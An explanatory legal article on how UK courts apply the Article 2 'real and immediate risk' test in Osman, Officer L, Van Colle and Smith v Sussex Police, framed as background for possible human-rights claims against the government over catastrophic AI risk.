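# How UK courts read "real and immediate risk" to life, from Van Colle to Rabone, and how claims over AI risk would fare

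## The right-to-life claim in UK law

Public authorities in the United Kingdom have a legal duty not to kill people and, in some circumstances, a duty to keep them from dying. Both duties come from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The Convention is a treaty among the member states of the Council of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg court) rules on complaints that a state has broken it. Since 2000, the Human Rights Act 1998 has also let people enforce most Convention rights against public authorities in UK courts.

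An authority can breach Article 2 by failing to act. If a police force, a hospital or a ministry knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to somebody's life and failed to take reasonable steps against it, that person or the bereaved family may have a claim. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, called "real and immediate risk" a high threshold in 2007 and 2008. Its successor, the Supreme Court, held in 2012 that a suicide risk of 5 to 20 per cent was enough. Courts would apply the same test to one kind of claim against the government over catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI systems cause deaths on a very large scale through misuse or loss of human control.

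### How a claim runs

Section 6 of the Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right. Public authorities include government departments, police forces, NHS trusts, courts and anyone else with functions of a public nature. They do not include Parliament or, ordinarily, private companies, so a claimant who fears what a company may do has to challenge the state's response to it. Under section 6(6), a failure to act counts as an act, but a failure to legislate does not.

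An authority also has a defence if an Act of Parliament left it no choice. The courts must read the Act compatibly with Convention rights so far as possible. If they can't, the higher courts may declare it incompatible. The declaration does not bind the parties to the case, and the Act stays in force because the courts cannot strike it down.

Only a victim can sue. Section 7 defines a victim as Article 34 of the Convention does, in the rule on who may complain to Strasbourg. Under that rule, a victim is a person whom the alleged breach directly affects. Citizens Advice's *Taking legal action about human rights* describes a victim in everyday terms as someone whom the act or decision affects personally, or is likely to. The Act provides a basis for "likely to" because section 7 covers an authority that "proposes to act" unlawfully and a person who "would be" a victim, so a claimant need not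 always wait for the harm. After a death, close relatives can bring the claim.

Someone who mainly wants to change what a public body is doing, rather than get money for what it has done, will usually apply for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the body acted lawfully. The claimant first needs the court's permission. A campaign group with a serious interest in the subject can often bring an ordinary judicial review in its own name, but section 7(3) requires the applicant in a Convention claim under the Act to be a victim.

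The time limit is one year from the act at issue, and a court can extend it if it thinks that fair. If the procedure has a stricter limit, that limit applies. Citizens Advice warns that the limit for judicial review is three months. When the complaint is that an authority did nothing for years, the starting date is open to argument.

Under section 8, the court may make any order within its powers that it considers just and appropriate, such as a declaration that the authority acted unlawfully or an order to retake a decision. It may award damages only if, after considering everything else, it finds them necessary for "just satisfaction", and it must take account of the principles on which Strasbourg awards compensation. Lord Brown explained this restraint in the House of Lords' *Chief Constable of the Hertfordshire Police v Van Colle* (2008), a case about the murder of a witness. He wrote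 that a Convention claim exists to uphold minimum standards and vindicate the right, whereas an ordinary civil action exists to compensate people for their losses.

He used the same reasoning to explain a rule that helps claimants. In negligence, a claimant must prove that the harm would probably not have happened but for the defendant's fault. Under the Convention, it generally appears to be enough that the victim lost a substantial chance of avoiding the harm.

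Section 2 requires a UK court to take Strasbourg case law into account, but not necessarily to follow it. UK judges normally follow a clear and settled line of Strasbourg decisions, and they can also go further. *Rabone and the rights to life of voluntary mental health patients* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2012) says that the Supreme Court's 2012 decision on suicide risk extended Article 2 beyond anything Strasbourg had yet decided.

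As of December 2026, the Act is still in force and the UK is still a party to the Convention. The government restated its commitment to the Convention in a parliamentary answer on 6 November (UK Parliament, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2026). *Immigration and the ECHR* (McKinney, Gower and Dawson, 2025) records that the Conservatives and Reform UK have both said they will leave the Convention. Reform would also repeal the Act, according to *Reform UK's Plans for Getting Tough on Illegal Immigration* (Brant and Butler, 2025).

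### The four duties in Article 2

The short text of Article 2 has grown a good deal of case law, which the UK Human Rights Blog sorts into four duties:

- The state must not take life, outside a few exceptions that Article 2 itself lists.
- It must properly investigate deaths for which it may be responsible, such as a fatal shooting by police.
- It must have laws and administrative systems that protect life in general. This is the framework duty, and it is wide: it runs from prosecuting murderers to training and regulating doctors.
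- It must sometimes take practical steps to protect particular people from a real and immediate risk to life. This is the operational duty.

Some judges call the framework duty the "systems duty". The UK Supreme Court used that label in its summary of *Maguire* (2023) and described the duty as providing general protection for everybody in the state's territory. The operational duty concerns "a specific person or persons" and arises when the authorities are on notice of a risk to life "of a particularly clear and pressing kind".

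Lawyers have to keep these two duties apart because each requires different evidence. A claimant who relies on the framework duty argues that the law or the system is deficient, for example because there is no licensing rule or inspectorate, or because nobody operates a procedure that exists on paper. The claimant doesn't have to show that any official was aware of a danger to a particular person. Such claims are difficult because courts allow governments a margin of appreciation, meaning room for choice in how they meet a Convention duty, and a government can usually point to some system it has in place.

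Officials can breach the operational duty even where the law itself is sound. The dispute is over what particular officials knew about a danger to particular people, and what they did about it. One serious mistake does not show that the whole system is defective, nor does a gap in the law show that anyone faced a real and immediate risk.

Such a risk is not sufficient either. A patient undergoing heart surgery may well face a real and immediate risk of death, but if the surgeon is merely careless, the case falls under the law of negligence rather than the operational duty. A claimant must therefore show first that the duty applies to the situation, and then that the authority breached it.

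The framework duty and the operational duty are easy to confuse in a claim about AI. A complaint that the UK has no adequate system for regulating advanced AI falls under the framework duty, while a complaint that ministers ignored a warning about one dangerous system falls under the operational duty. The "real and immediate risk" test applies to the second complaint but not the first.

### Osman v United Kingdom

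The test for the operational duty comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998).

In 1986 the headmaster of a London school noticed that a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman, who was about 14. Paget-Lewis photographed the boy, gave him money, and followed home another pupil, Leslie Green, whom he saw as a rival. In March 1987 sexual graffiti about the two boys appeared around the school, and somebody stole their files from the school office. In April Paget-Lewis changed his surname to Osman. The headmaster spoke to the police several times that spring, and wrote to tell the education authority that he was worried about Ahmet's safety. The authority's psychiatrist thought the teacher's judgment was "reprehensibly suspect" but did not think he was ill.

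Over the following months someone threw a brick through the Osmans' window, burst their car tyres, smashed the windscreen and jammed the front door lock with superglue. In December Paget-Lewis's car hit a van in which Leslie Green was a passenger, and the van's driver recalled Paget-Lewis saying that in a few months he would be "doing life". Police went to arrest him for criminal damage on 17 December, but he was not there. In January they put his name on the national police computer. On 7 March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet's father, Ali Osman, dead and seriously wounded Ahmet, then drove to the deputy head's house, wounded him and killed his son. When he was arrested, he asked the police why they hadn't stopped him, when he had given them all the warning signs.

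The Human Rights Act did not yet exist, so Ahmet and his mother sued the police for negligence. They lost before any trial and went to the European Court of Human Rights, where they lost on Article 2 as well. The court found no stage at which the police knew or ought to have known that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk. The vandalism was not life-threatening, and no evidence tied Paget-Lewis to it. The psychiatrist had seen him three times and found no mental illness. What threats he made seemed to be aimed at the deputy head. The court did find a breach of Article 6(1), the right of access to a court, because of the way the UK courts had disposed of the negligence claim.

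### The parts of the Osman test

To succeed under the Osman test, a claimant must show that the authorities knew or ought to have known, at the time, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person or persons. The claimant must also show that the authorities failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid that risk.

The courts treat an authority as knowing what it should have found out. The UK government had argued that a claimant had to show gross negligence or wilful disregard of the duty to protect life, but the Strasbourg court rejected that standard as too rigid. It still judged the police on the information available at the time and gave real weight to professional opinion. The judges reasoned that the police could hardly have been expected to see a propensity to violence if a psychiatrist had seen none. An authority with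 reassuring expert advice is therefore in a fairly strong position, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

The Osman judgment does not define "real" or "immediate". In 2012 the Supreme Court defined "real" as substantial or significant and "immediate" as present and continuing.

The original wording covers risks to "an identified individual or individuals" from "the criminal acts of a third party". Later cases loosened both conditions. The UK Human Rights Blog lists decisions that apply, or might apply, the operational duty to prisoners at risk of suicide, military conscripts, an elderly resident whom a council was moving between care homes, and the inhabitants of a slum in Turkey after methane exploded in the neighbouring rubbish tip. Most of these people were in some way under the state's care or control. The slum-dwellers were not, but officials could still have identified them by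 where they lived. Osman leaves open whether the duty could ever extend to a whole population.

The government had also wanted to limit the duty to cases where the state has assumed responsibility for a person's safety, for instance by detaining or treating them. The court did not include that condition in its test, but UK courts have since treated assumption of responsibility as a reason for holding that the duty applies.

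The steps must be reasonable and within the authority's powers. The police could not search Paget-Lewis's home or detain him without the level of suspicion the law required, and he had rights of his own, including the presumption of innocence. A claimant must therefore specify which power the authority should have used, when, and to what effect. The judgment is not quite consistent about the effect required. The test covers measures that "might" have avoided the risk, but when the judges rejected the family's list of missed opportunities, they observed that nobody could say those measures "would in fact" have neutralised the threat. Lord Brown's "substantial chance" is closer to the test as stated than to the way the Strasbourg judges applied it.

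The duty must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. The court reasoned that policing a modern society is difficult, human conduct is unpredictable, and the authorities must choose among priorities with limited resources, so "not every claimed risk to life" obliges the state to act. Judges tend to apply this principle when deciding how much knowledge to expect of an official and how much action is reasonable, rather than as a separate test at the end.

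### Which decisions bind

Until October 2009, the UK's highest court was a committee of judges in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament. The new Supreme Court then took over its work. House of Lords rulings still bind the High Court and the Court of Appeal, just as Supreme Court rulings do. The Supreme Court can depart from its own rulings and those of the House of Lords, but seldom does.

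The Court of Appeal rejected the Osmans' negligence claim against the police in 1992. Lord Justice McCowan thought it arguable that the police had a "very close degree of proximity" to the family, amounting to a special relationship. But in *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* the House of Lords had ruled on public policy grounds that the police could not be sued in negligence over how they investigate crime, and he could find no relevant distinction between the two cases.

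Lower courts must normally follow such precedents even when Strasbourg has since taken a different view. The House of Lords set this rule in *Kay v Lambeth* (2006), with an exception for extreme cases, and left the highest court to resolve any conflict. A High Court judge hearing a claim about AI would therefore follow the interpretation of *Osman* in House of Lords and Supreme Court decisions, beginning with those of 2007 and 2008.

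## Officer L and Van Colle: a high threshold judged without hindsight

The 2007 decision, *In re Officer L*, arose from a public inquiry into the death of Robert Hamill, a Catholic man who died after a fight in Portadown, Northern Ireland, in 1997. His family said that the attack was sectarian, that police officers in a nearby Land Rover did nothing to stop it, and that an officer later obstructed the investigation. The inquiry panel wanted evidence from former members of the Royal Ulster Constabulary who had retired or were serving in the force that replaced it. Some asked to testify anonymously and behind a screen because they feared attacks by dissident republicans.

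The police knew of a general threat to all officers but of no specific threat to these witnesses, according to the New Law Journal's *In re Officer L* (2007). The panel asked whether testifying by name would materially increase the risk to each witness's life, and refused all but one of the applications. The witnesses then won in the High Court and the Court of Appeal of Northern Ireland. They mainly argued that the panel had asked the wrong question, as the Robert Hamill Inquiry's *Decision of the House of Lords in Re Officer L* (2007) explains. They relied on a 2001 English case about soldiers whom the Bloody Sunday Inquiry wanted to question in Londonderry. In that case, the Court of Appeal said that Article 2 could apply to a risk well below "real and immediate" if a public authority was about to create the risk itself.

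The House of Lords unanimously ruled for the Hamill inquiry. Lord Carswell wrote the leading opinion, and its paragraphs 20 and 21 have remained important.

### Lord Carswell's two paragraphs

In paragraph 20 Lord Carswell defined a real risk as one that is "objectively verified" and an immediate risk as one that is "present and continuing", wording he took from a 2004 Northern Irish judgment. He also wrote there that "the threshold is high" and that the standard is "constant and not variable with the type of act in contemplation", so the argument from the soldiers' case failed.

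Lawyers have since used the two phrases for opposite purposes. The Chief Constable in *Van Colle* relied on the high threshold. In 2026, counsel for the police at the Omagh bombing inquiry sought anonymity for four retired officers, arguing that the danger to them was present and continuing, and therefore immediate. Lord Carswell evidently saw no conflict between them, and neither did Mr Justice McCloskey. In *A Police Officer's Application (Leave Stage)* (2012), he summarised paragraph 20 as requiring a risk that is objectively verified, present and continuing, and added that a claimant must overcome a high threshold to establish one.

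The definition doesn't explain what makes the threshold high, though. A threat can be well attested and last for months while the chance of it being carried out stays small. In the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Ruling on Applications for Anonymity*, the chair called Lord Carswell's definition "well settled" and added a gloss from a 2012 Northern Ireland Court of Appeal decision. Under that gloss, an objectively verified risk is real if it is "neither fanciful nor trivial", which does not sound like a high threshold.

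In *Officer L*, the Lords did not have to measure any particular risk against the threshold. As McCloskey recounts, the panel started from the view that the existing danger to the witnesses fell short of the Article 2 level. It then found that testifying by name would not materially increase that danger, so it did not need to decide how large an increase would be enough.

Lord Carswell also treated a witness's fear as evidence of a real risk but not proof of one. The court must decide whether the fear is objectively well founded, and a witness who dismisses the danger may still be at real risk. A judge would treat an AI researcher's sincere alarm the same way and ask what it was based on.

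Paragraph 21 concerns what the authority must do once there is a real and immediate risk. It must act reasonably, given the circumstances, how easy or difficult the precautions are, and the resources available. Lord Carswell saw this as a form of proportionality, a fair balance between the rights of the individual and those of the community. The Lords left open whether a decision-maker who finds that a measure would create a real and immediate risk to life may still go ahead with it because of a competing public interest. They also sent one remaining complaint, that the panel's ruling was simply unreasonable, back to the High Court in Belfast.

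In *Officer L*, nobody had attacked the witnesses, and the panel had to judge what might happen if they gave their names. A claimant who wanted the government to act against a dangerous AI system before it killed anyone would be asking a judge for the same kind of forecast. *Van Colle* came to court after a murder, which creates a temptation to judge the risk with hindsight.

### The murder of Giles Van Colle

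In September 1999 Giles Van Colle, an optometrist, hired a man who called himself Lee Jordan and whom the courts knew as Daniel Brougham. The alias hid a criminal record. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Van Colle v. the United Kingdom* (2012) lists a £156 fine for common assault in 1993 and a matter of disorderly behaviour in 1999. When Giles queried Brougham's national insurance number, Brougham raised his voice and trapped him against a wall. Brougham stopped coming to work that December.

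In February 2000 Detective Constable Ridley arrested Brougham on suspicion of stealing from another firm, Southern Counties, and searched his garage. The garage contained optical equipment, some of which Giles recognised as his. In April the police charged Brougham with three offences of theft and deception. The goods were worth about £4,000 in all, of which Giles's were worth about £500. The other alleged victims were Southern Counties and Alpha Optical, a supplier owned by a Mr Panayiotou. Brougham got bail without conditions.

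Brougham then began approaching witnesses. That summer he offered Mr Heward of Southern Counties £1,000 not to give evidence. In August he offered to pay Mr Panayiotou for the Alpha Optical goods, and on 13 October he offered him a bribe. The same day he rang Giles, said he knew where Giles, his parents and his businesses were, and added, "If you don't drop the charges you will be in danger." Giles told a customer that he had just received a death threat. He called the emergency number, and an officer told him to report the call to Ridley, which he did a few days later. Around 17 October Brougham offered £400 to another Southern Counties witness, Mr Atkinson.

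There were also three fires. Giles's car burned on 24 September, and a fireman thought it was an accident. Mrs Panayiotou's car burned on 28 October, and an outbuilding at her husband's business burned early the next day. Mr Panayiotou asked Ridley whether Brougham could be responsible. Ridley thought it unlikely and suggested contacting the Metropolitan Police, who told him they had no evidence of arson. On 10 November Giles's insurers wrote that an investigator considered the fire in his car consistent with a malicious attack. Giles asked his mother whether there could be a link to Brougham, but she replied that they had been watching too much television, and he did not tell the police.

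By then Ridley was working on an urgent murder inquiry at another station. On 9 November Brougham rang Giles again and told him, with some abuse, to get Alpha Optical to drop the charges. Giles left Ridley a message that day. Ridley asked for a written account and received it on 21 November. On the afternoon of the 22nd he arranged to take a statement the next day, and he meant to arrest Brougham for witness intimidation after that. At about half past seven that evening, Brougham shot Giles dead as he was leaving work.

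A court convicted Brougham of murder in March 2002. The following year a police disciplinary panel of a deputy chief constable and two superintendents found that Ridley had failed to perform his duties conscientiously and diligently. The panel saw an "escalating situation of intimidation" and thought Ridley had been in a unique position to notice it. They thought he should have arrested Brougham, but accepted that an arrest might not have prevented the murder. They fined him five days' pay.

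### An easier test for witnesses

Giles's parents sued the Chief Constable under the Human Rights Act. The High Court found a breach of Article 2 in March 2006, and the Court of Appeal agreed in April 2007, three months before *Officer L*.

Both courts thought that the ordinary Osman threshold was too high for someone in Giles's position. The state had asked him to testify, which exposed him to a danger that other people did not share, so he could expect a reasonable level of protection. The High Court took its formula from a 2003 judgment that built on the soldiers' case. Under that formula, a risk that exists on the facts is real, and "immediate" can mean just that the risk is present and continuing. The court then uses common sense and common humanity to decide whether the state had to act.

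In 2006 the High Court treated "present and continuing" as part of a relaxed test for people whom the state had endangered. Sixteen months later Lord Carswell used the same words to define the ordinary test. When *Van Colle* reached the House of Lords, Lord Hope set out the High Court's version and criticised the idea of a special category of witnesses, but he did not mention that the Lords had just approved half of the formula.

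The five judges unanimously held that there is one test. Lord Bingham pointed out that Strasbourg had laid down a single test and applied it in very different situations, including the killing of a prisoner by his cellmate and the methane explosion at the Turkish rubbish tip. Lord Hope added that the Strasbourg judges in *Osman* could have left each court to decide on the facts whether a duty would place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police. Instead, they wrote those limits into the test, so in his view the limits apply in every case. The Lords did not think the soldiers' case had reached the wrong result. Lord Brown explained that result by the ordinary public law principles of fairness, reasonableness and proportionality, without needing Article 2.

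The test is constant, but the claimant's circumstances still matter because they can increase the danger. Lord Brown accepted that Giles's role as a witness mattered, but only so far as it made Brougham more likely to carry out his threat. Lord Hope gave the example of someone who runs a real and immediate risk by agreeing to become a police informer, and whom the police may well have to protect as a result.

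After *Van Colle*, a claimant faces the same test even when the government helped to create the danger, whether by summoning a witness or by promoting an industry. The claimant can still use the government's part in creating the danger as evidence that officials knew about it or that it was serious.

### Lord Bingham's eleven points

The House of Lords found that the lower courts had got the law wrong, so it had to apply the ordinary test itself. Lord Bingham, who gave the main opinion, said the central question was whether the detective, Ridley, making a reasonable and informed judgment on what he knew at the time, should have appreciated that there was a real and immediate risk to Giles's life. If so, there was a breach, because Ridley had not taken appropriate steps. Lord Bingham went through eleven matters and thought that none of them would have alerted a reasonable officer to such a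 risk.

| Matter | Did Ridley know? | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The charges against Brougham | Yes | They were minor. An experienced detective would see nothing unusual in the case and would think a prison sentence possible but improbable. |
| 2. Brougham's record | Yes | He was a petty offender. The only hint of violence was a seven-year-old conviction for common assault, and nothing linked him to a gang. |
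| 3. The approach to Mr Heward | No | It was irrelevant, because nobody had reported it. |
| 4. The August offer to pay Mr Panayiotou for the goods | Yes | It was irregular but not sinister, and did not suggest violence to anyone. |
| 5. The fire in Giles's car | No | It could have had no effect on Ridley's state of mind. |
| 6. The bribe offered to Mr Panayiotou on 13 October | Yes | It was a serious crime, but a man who offers money might well seem unlikely to turn to violence. |
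| 7. The call to Giles on 13 October | Yes | It was intimidation, but there was no explicit death threat, nobody had positively identified the caller, and Giles took some days to contact Ridley. The chance of Brougham acting on it "could reasonably be seen as remote". |
| 8. The bribe offered to Mr Atkinson | No | It was irrelevant, because nobody had reported it. |
| 9. The fire in Mrs Panayiotou's car | Yes | It might have been an accident or a firework. Even if Brougham did it, it hardly suggested a threat to Giles's life. |
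| 10. The fire in the outbuilding | Yes | No investigator at the time concluded that it was deliberate. Burning an unlocked store of old equipment threatened nobody's life. |
| 11. The call to Giles on 9 November | Yes | It was unpleasant and aggressive but contained no threat. |

The charges were minor, and it is hard to see why a detective would expect a man to commit murder to avoid a conviction that might not even put him in prison. The treatment of the October call is less convincing. Lord Bingham accepted that Giles had understandably taken it as a death threat, but counted Giles's delay of a few days in ringing Ridley against the claim. Giles had rung the police at once, though, and an officer had written the threat down.

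Lord Bingham also considered the events mostly one at a time. In his view, a bribe did not suggest violence, a fire in an empty car did not suggest murder, and an abusive phone call was only abuse. The disciplinary panel and the lower courts had considered the events together, with the trial approaching and the same man apparently behind all of them. The High Court thought that by early November "a disturbing pattern of behaviour was emerging", and that reasonable enquiries would have revealed it. Lord Bingham never quite answered that argument, though he presumably thought that several weak signs of violence do not add up to a strong one.

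### Hindsight and what an officer ought to find out

The family's strongest evidence came from Ridley himself. He admitted at trial that the October call was a serious threat, that it indicated a risk to Giles's life, and that he should have realised this at the time. He also said he had never thought about Giles's safety.

Lord Bingham put little weight on any of this. A conscientious officer who has lost a witness will reproach himself for not taking every step that hindsight suggests. Ridley hadn't thought about protection because he hadn't perceived a danger to life, and the court had to decide whether he should have perceived one. The family argued that he could have discovered the truth about the Panayiotou fires if he had pursued them, since investigators did so after the murder. But those investigators were working on a murder case, and Lord Bingham wrote that it was "unrealistic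 to suppose" that a minor theft could have seemed to merit the same effort.

He thought the words "at the time" in the Osman test were crucial, because after a killing it is all too easy to read the earlier events in the light of it, as he believed the Court of Appeal had done. The Court of Appeal, however, had said that it was judging Ridley without hindsight, and that the disciplinary panel, a group of experienced police officers, had done so too. Lord Bingham replied that the panel had never suggested that Ridley should have foreseen an imminent threat to Giles's life, and had imposed a very modest penalty. This is not a strong reply, because the charge concerned Ridley's handling of improper contacts with witnesses, and the panel could convict him without deciding how much danger Giles was in.

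Lord Bingham agreed that "stupidity, lack of imagination and inertia" do not excuse an authority that fails to enquire further when what it already knows ought to make it do so. The court will treat its officials as knowing what those enquiries would have revealed. He nevertheless set aside three of his eleven matters because nobody had reported them to Ridley. Leaving out the two bribes makes little difference, since he thought bribery pointed away from violence. The fire in Giles's car is harder to dismiss, because including it means that two witnesses in the same small case had suffered three fires in five weeks. The High Court thought it likely that Giles would have mentioned his own fire if Ridley had investigated the others and told him about them.

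Lord Phillips said in the House of Lords that "ought to have known" could mean either that the police should have appreciated the risk from the information they had, or that with due diligence they would have acquired information revealing it. He thought Strasbourg probably meant the first, but he did not decide the point because he thought the claim failed either way. Lord Bingham's remark about inertia falls between these readings. Under it, officials are responsible for what an enquiry would have revealed, but only if something they already knew called for one.

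The choice between them could decide a claim about a technology that officials do not fully understand. If courts consider only the information a department held, the department benefits from having investigated less. If they ask what diligent officials would have found, they have to decide how much investigation was reasonable. *Van Colle* shows how easily a busy authority can persuade a court that it had no reason to investigate further.

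### How high is "high"?

All five judges regarded the test as demanding, but they described it carefully. Lord Bingham saw force in the argument that *Osman* is clear and "calls for no judicial exegesis". But he added that a court should not lightly find that a public authority has violated a fundamental right, because that would also mean the UK had broken an important international convention.

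At paragraph 66, Lord Hope read Lord Carswell's phrase about a high threshold as a comment on the Strasbourg test and "not as a qualification or a gloss upon it", and said the test needed no further explanation. But in the next two paragraphs he used "imminent" rather than "immediate". He said nothing indicated that Brougham's threat was seriously meant "or, more importantly, was imminent", and that Ridley could not have foreseen a risk that was "both real and imminent". An imminent danger is about to strike, whereas a danger can be present and continuing for months. The Court of Appeal had found that the risk to Giles would remain immediate until the date of the trial, which makes sense only if "immediate" means something like "present and continuing". Counsel later relied on Lord Hope's opinion to argue that "immediate" means "imminent", but the Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2012.

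In the House of Lords, Lord Brown described the test in the strongest terms, calling it "clearly a stringent one which will not easily be satisfied" (paragraph 115). He cited *Osman*, where even "comparatively extreme" facts had not been enough. He thought the Van Colles' claim failed by a wider margin, and Lord Bingham also found the warning signs much less clear than in *Osman*.

The comparison is debatable. Paget-Lewis's campaign against the Osmans was longer and stranger, and he had talked of committing a massacre. But Brougham had threatened the man he later killed, in words that a police officer wrote down, and had an obvious motive tied to a trial date. The claim in *Osman* also failed largely for lack of evidence against the teacher, so the case shows that officials without clear information will probably escape liability, but not how likely a death must be for them to be liable once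 they have that information.

Lord Brown's figures help to explain the judges' caution. He cited Home Office and police statistics showing that one crime in ten led to an incident of intimidation, and a report in *The Times* that the police had warned over a thousand people in the previous year that they were the targets of murder plots. If every threat to a witness triggered the operational duty, the police would have an enormous number of people to protect. But the warnings also show that the police could already identify a large group of people whose danger they considered serious enough to tell them about.

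### Law or facts?

The Lords' correction of the law probably did not decide the case by itself. The Court of Appeal had approved the relaxed approach, but it concluded in the ordinary language of *Osman* that the police should have known of a real and immediate risk to Giles's life. Nobody can be sure what it would have decided if it had ignored his status as a witness. Still, its detailed reasons concerned the calls, the fires and what Ridley should have made of them, and the Lords disagreed with it on those too.

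The Court of Appeal and Lord Bingham treated the police force's own guidance differently. Hertfordshire police had a written protocol on witness intimidation, which required officers to assess the risk and suggested measures such as panic alarms, temporary accommodation and bail conditions. Ridley had never heard of it. The Court of Appeal judged him as though his force had given him proper guidance, which made his failure to consider protection look much worse. Lord Bingham thought the lower courts had given undue significance to Giles's role as a witness, and he did not use the protocol in his eleven points. A later claimant can still use an authority's own guidance to show what the authority knew about a type of danger, but it is less useful for showing that a particular person was in danger.

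Otherwise the courts disagreed about what a sensible detective would have inferred from facts that were hardly in dispute. Four judges in the lower courts thought he would have seen a threat to life, and five in the Lords thought he would not. None of the Lords said how probable the murder had to look before the duty arose. Lord Bingham thought the chance of Brougham carrying out his October threat could reasonably seem "remote". If he was right, the claim would have failed even under a fairly modest threshold.

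*Van Colle* is therefore firm authority that the test is constant and that courts must apply it without hindsight. It is weaker authority on the level of risk required, because the judges did not think the case came close to meeting the threshold. This left the Supreme Court more room to decide that level in 2012 than the words "high" and "stringent" suggest.

### The Strasbourg judgment of 2012

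Giles's parents took their complaint to Strasbourg, where the European Court of Human Rights gave judgment on 13 November 2012. It accepted that they could complain as victims in their own right, but found no violation of Article 2.

They argued in the alternative that the threshold should be lower where the state had placed someone in danger. Witnesses are a limited group whose names the police already know, they said, so protecting them would not impose the open-ended burden that had worried the judges in *Osman*. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, also argued for a lower threshold. The UK government replied that witnesses are not such a small group. In 2009–10 prosecutors brought more than 18,000 cases in the Crown Court and nearly 40,000 in the magistrates' courts, excluding motoring offences, and most of them involved civilian witnesses. Serious violence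 against a witness was rare, and about 2,000 serious cases were receiving protective measures.

The Strasbourg court sided with the government. It had applied the Osman test many times to people whom the state had put in a vulnerable position, including prisoners who killed themselves or were killed by others, and had never lowered the test for them. Vulnerability was one of the circumstances to consider in deciding whether the authorities should have known of the risk. Strasbourg and the House of Lords therefore both hold that the standard stays constant.

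The family also objected to the Lords' language, and the Commission complained that the Lords had set an impossibly high threshold even if they had chosen the right test. The Strasbourg judges did not think that the passages departed from *Osman*. Nor did they see any sign that the result had been influenced by *Smith v Chief Constable of Sussex Police*, a negligence appeal the Lords heard at the same time, in which Lord Bingham had wanted the claimant to win. They allowed the Lords a certain margin of appreciation in assessing the case, but said that they must still examine it with particular care because it concerned the right to life.

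The judges then asked whether there was any decisive stage at which the police knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk from Brougham. Ridley admitted that he had never considered protecting Giles, but the question was objective, as in *Officer L*, so the judges asked whether he ought to have considered it. They gave weight to much the same circumstances as Lord Bingham had. The prosecution was unremarkable, and Giles was not its main witness, since he only had to identify £500 worth of property. Brougham had no known history of using weapons or of mental illness.

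In *Case of Van Colle v. the United Kingdom*, Judge Vučinić (2012) wrote that he had voted with the court "with considerable hesitation". He accepted that the Lords had applied the Osman test properly "in a technical sense", but thought it should have been very clear from the start that Brougham was violent and dangerous.

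## Smith v Sussex Police: why negligence law offers no easier route

The House of Lords heard *Smith v Chief Constable of Sussex Police*, a negligence appeal, together with *Van Colle*. The warnings in *Smith* were much plainer than those in *Van Colle*, and the victim survived.

Mr Smith had separated from a violent partner, Gareth Jeffrey. *Who Has First Claim on “The Loyalty of the Law”?* (Brennan, 2009) describes what followed. In January 2003 Jeffrey began sending Mr Smith abusive and threatening messages. He sent about a hundred texts in February alone, one of which read "U are dead". On 24 February Mr Smith told the Brighton police. Two officers came to see him at once but would not look at the texts, made no notes and took no statement. They said they would trace the calls and had him fill in forms at the station the next day. The forms gave them Jeffrey's home address, but they carried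 on with the trace, which they expected to take four weeks.

Mr Smith went to London and reported further threats at Savile Row police station. Officers there rang Brighton police, who assured them the case was in hand. On 2 March, back in Brighton, he told an inspector that he believed his life was in danger. The inspector made no note either, said the case was going well, and told him to ring 999 if he feared for his safety. Eight days later Jeffrey attacked him with a claw hammer, fracturing his skull in three places and leaving him with lasting brain damage. Jeffrey got ten years in prison for making threats to kill and causing grievous bodily harm.

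### A claim without the Osman test

Mr Smith sued the police in negligence. He was out of time for a Convention claim under the Human Rights Act, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Duties of Police Include Positive Action to Promote Right to Life*. The Lords therefore never applied the Osman test to his case. They had to decide whether the police owed him a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care for his safety. Without that duty, a negligence claim fails however careless the defendant was.

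In 2008 the courts usually recognised a new duty of care only if the harm was foreseeable, the parties' relationship was close enough, and the duty would be fair, just and reasonable. The main obstacle for Mr Smith was *Hill*, the ruling against negligence claims over police investigations that had defeated the Osmans. In *Hill*, the mother of a victim of the serial killer Peter Sutcliffe, the Yorkshire Ripper, complained that the police should have caught him sooner. In *Brooks* (2005), a friend of the murdered teenager Stephen Lawrence sued over how officers had treated him after the attack, and the Lords applied the same principle.

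The Chief Constable asked the Brighton County Court to strike out Mr Smith's claim. A court can strike out a claim that would fail in law even if every alleged fact were proved. The judges therefore assumed that Mr Smith's account was true, and Sussex Police never had to give their side. The county court struck the claim out, the Court of Appeal reinstated it, and the House of Lords struck it out again by four votes to one.

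### Lord Bingham's liability principle

Lord Bingham, who had written the main opinion against the Van Colles, was the only judge in the House of Lords who would have let Mr Smith's claim go ahead. At paragraph 44 he proposed what he called "the liability principle". If a member of the public gave a police officer "apparently credible evidence" of "a specific and imminent threat" to their own life or physical safety, from someone whose identity and whereabouts were known, the officer would have to take reasonable steps to assess the threat and, if appropriate, prevent it.

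He drew the principle narrowly enough to be consistent with the decisions in *Hill* and *Brooks*. In *Hill* the police had not identified Sutcliffe as a suspect and knew of no specific threat to the claimant's daughter, and in *Brooks* there was no evidence that anyone was threatening the claimant. Mr Smith, however, had told the police in person who was threatening to kill him.

Lord Hope remarked that Lord Bingham's principle owed much to *Osman*, but it was wider than *Osman* in one respect and narrower in two. It covered threats of injury as well as death. However, it required the victim to hand over the evidence, whereas under *Osman* an authority can be liable for failing to recognise a risk that nobody explicitly reported. It also required the threat to be "imminent", not just "immediate".

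### Why the other four judges refused

The majority's main worry was defensive policing. In the House of Lords, Lord Brown said that if these claims were allowed, the police would be liable to the person threatened for doing too little, but not to the person accused of making threats for doing too much. He expected them to arrest and charge more people, oppose bail more often, and give these complaints priority over other dangers they knew about. He also thought fighting the claims would take time and money away from police work, especially if a court had to examine how a force had divided its officers among competing tasks.

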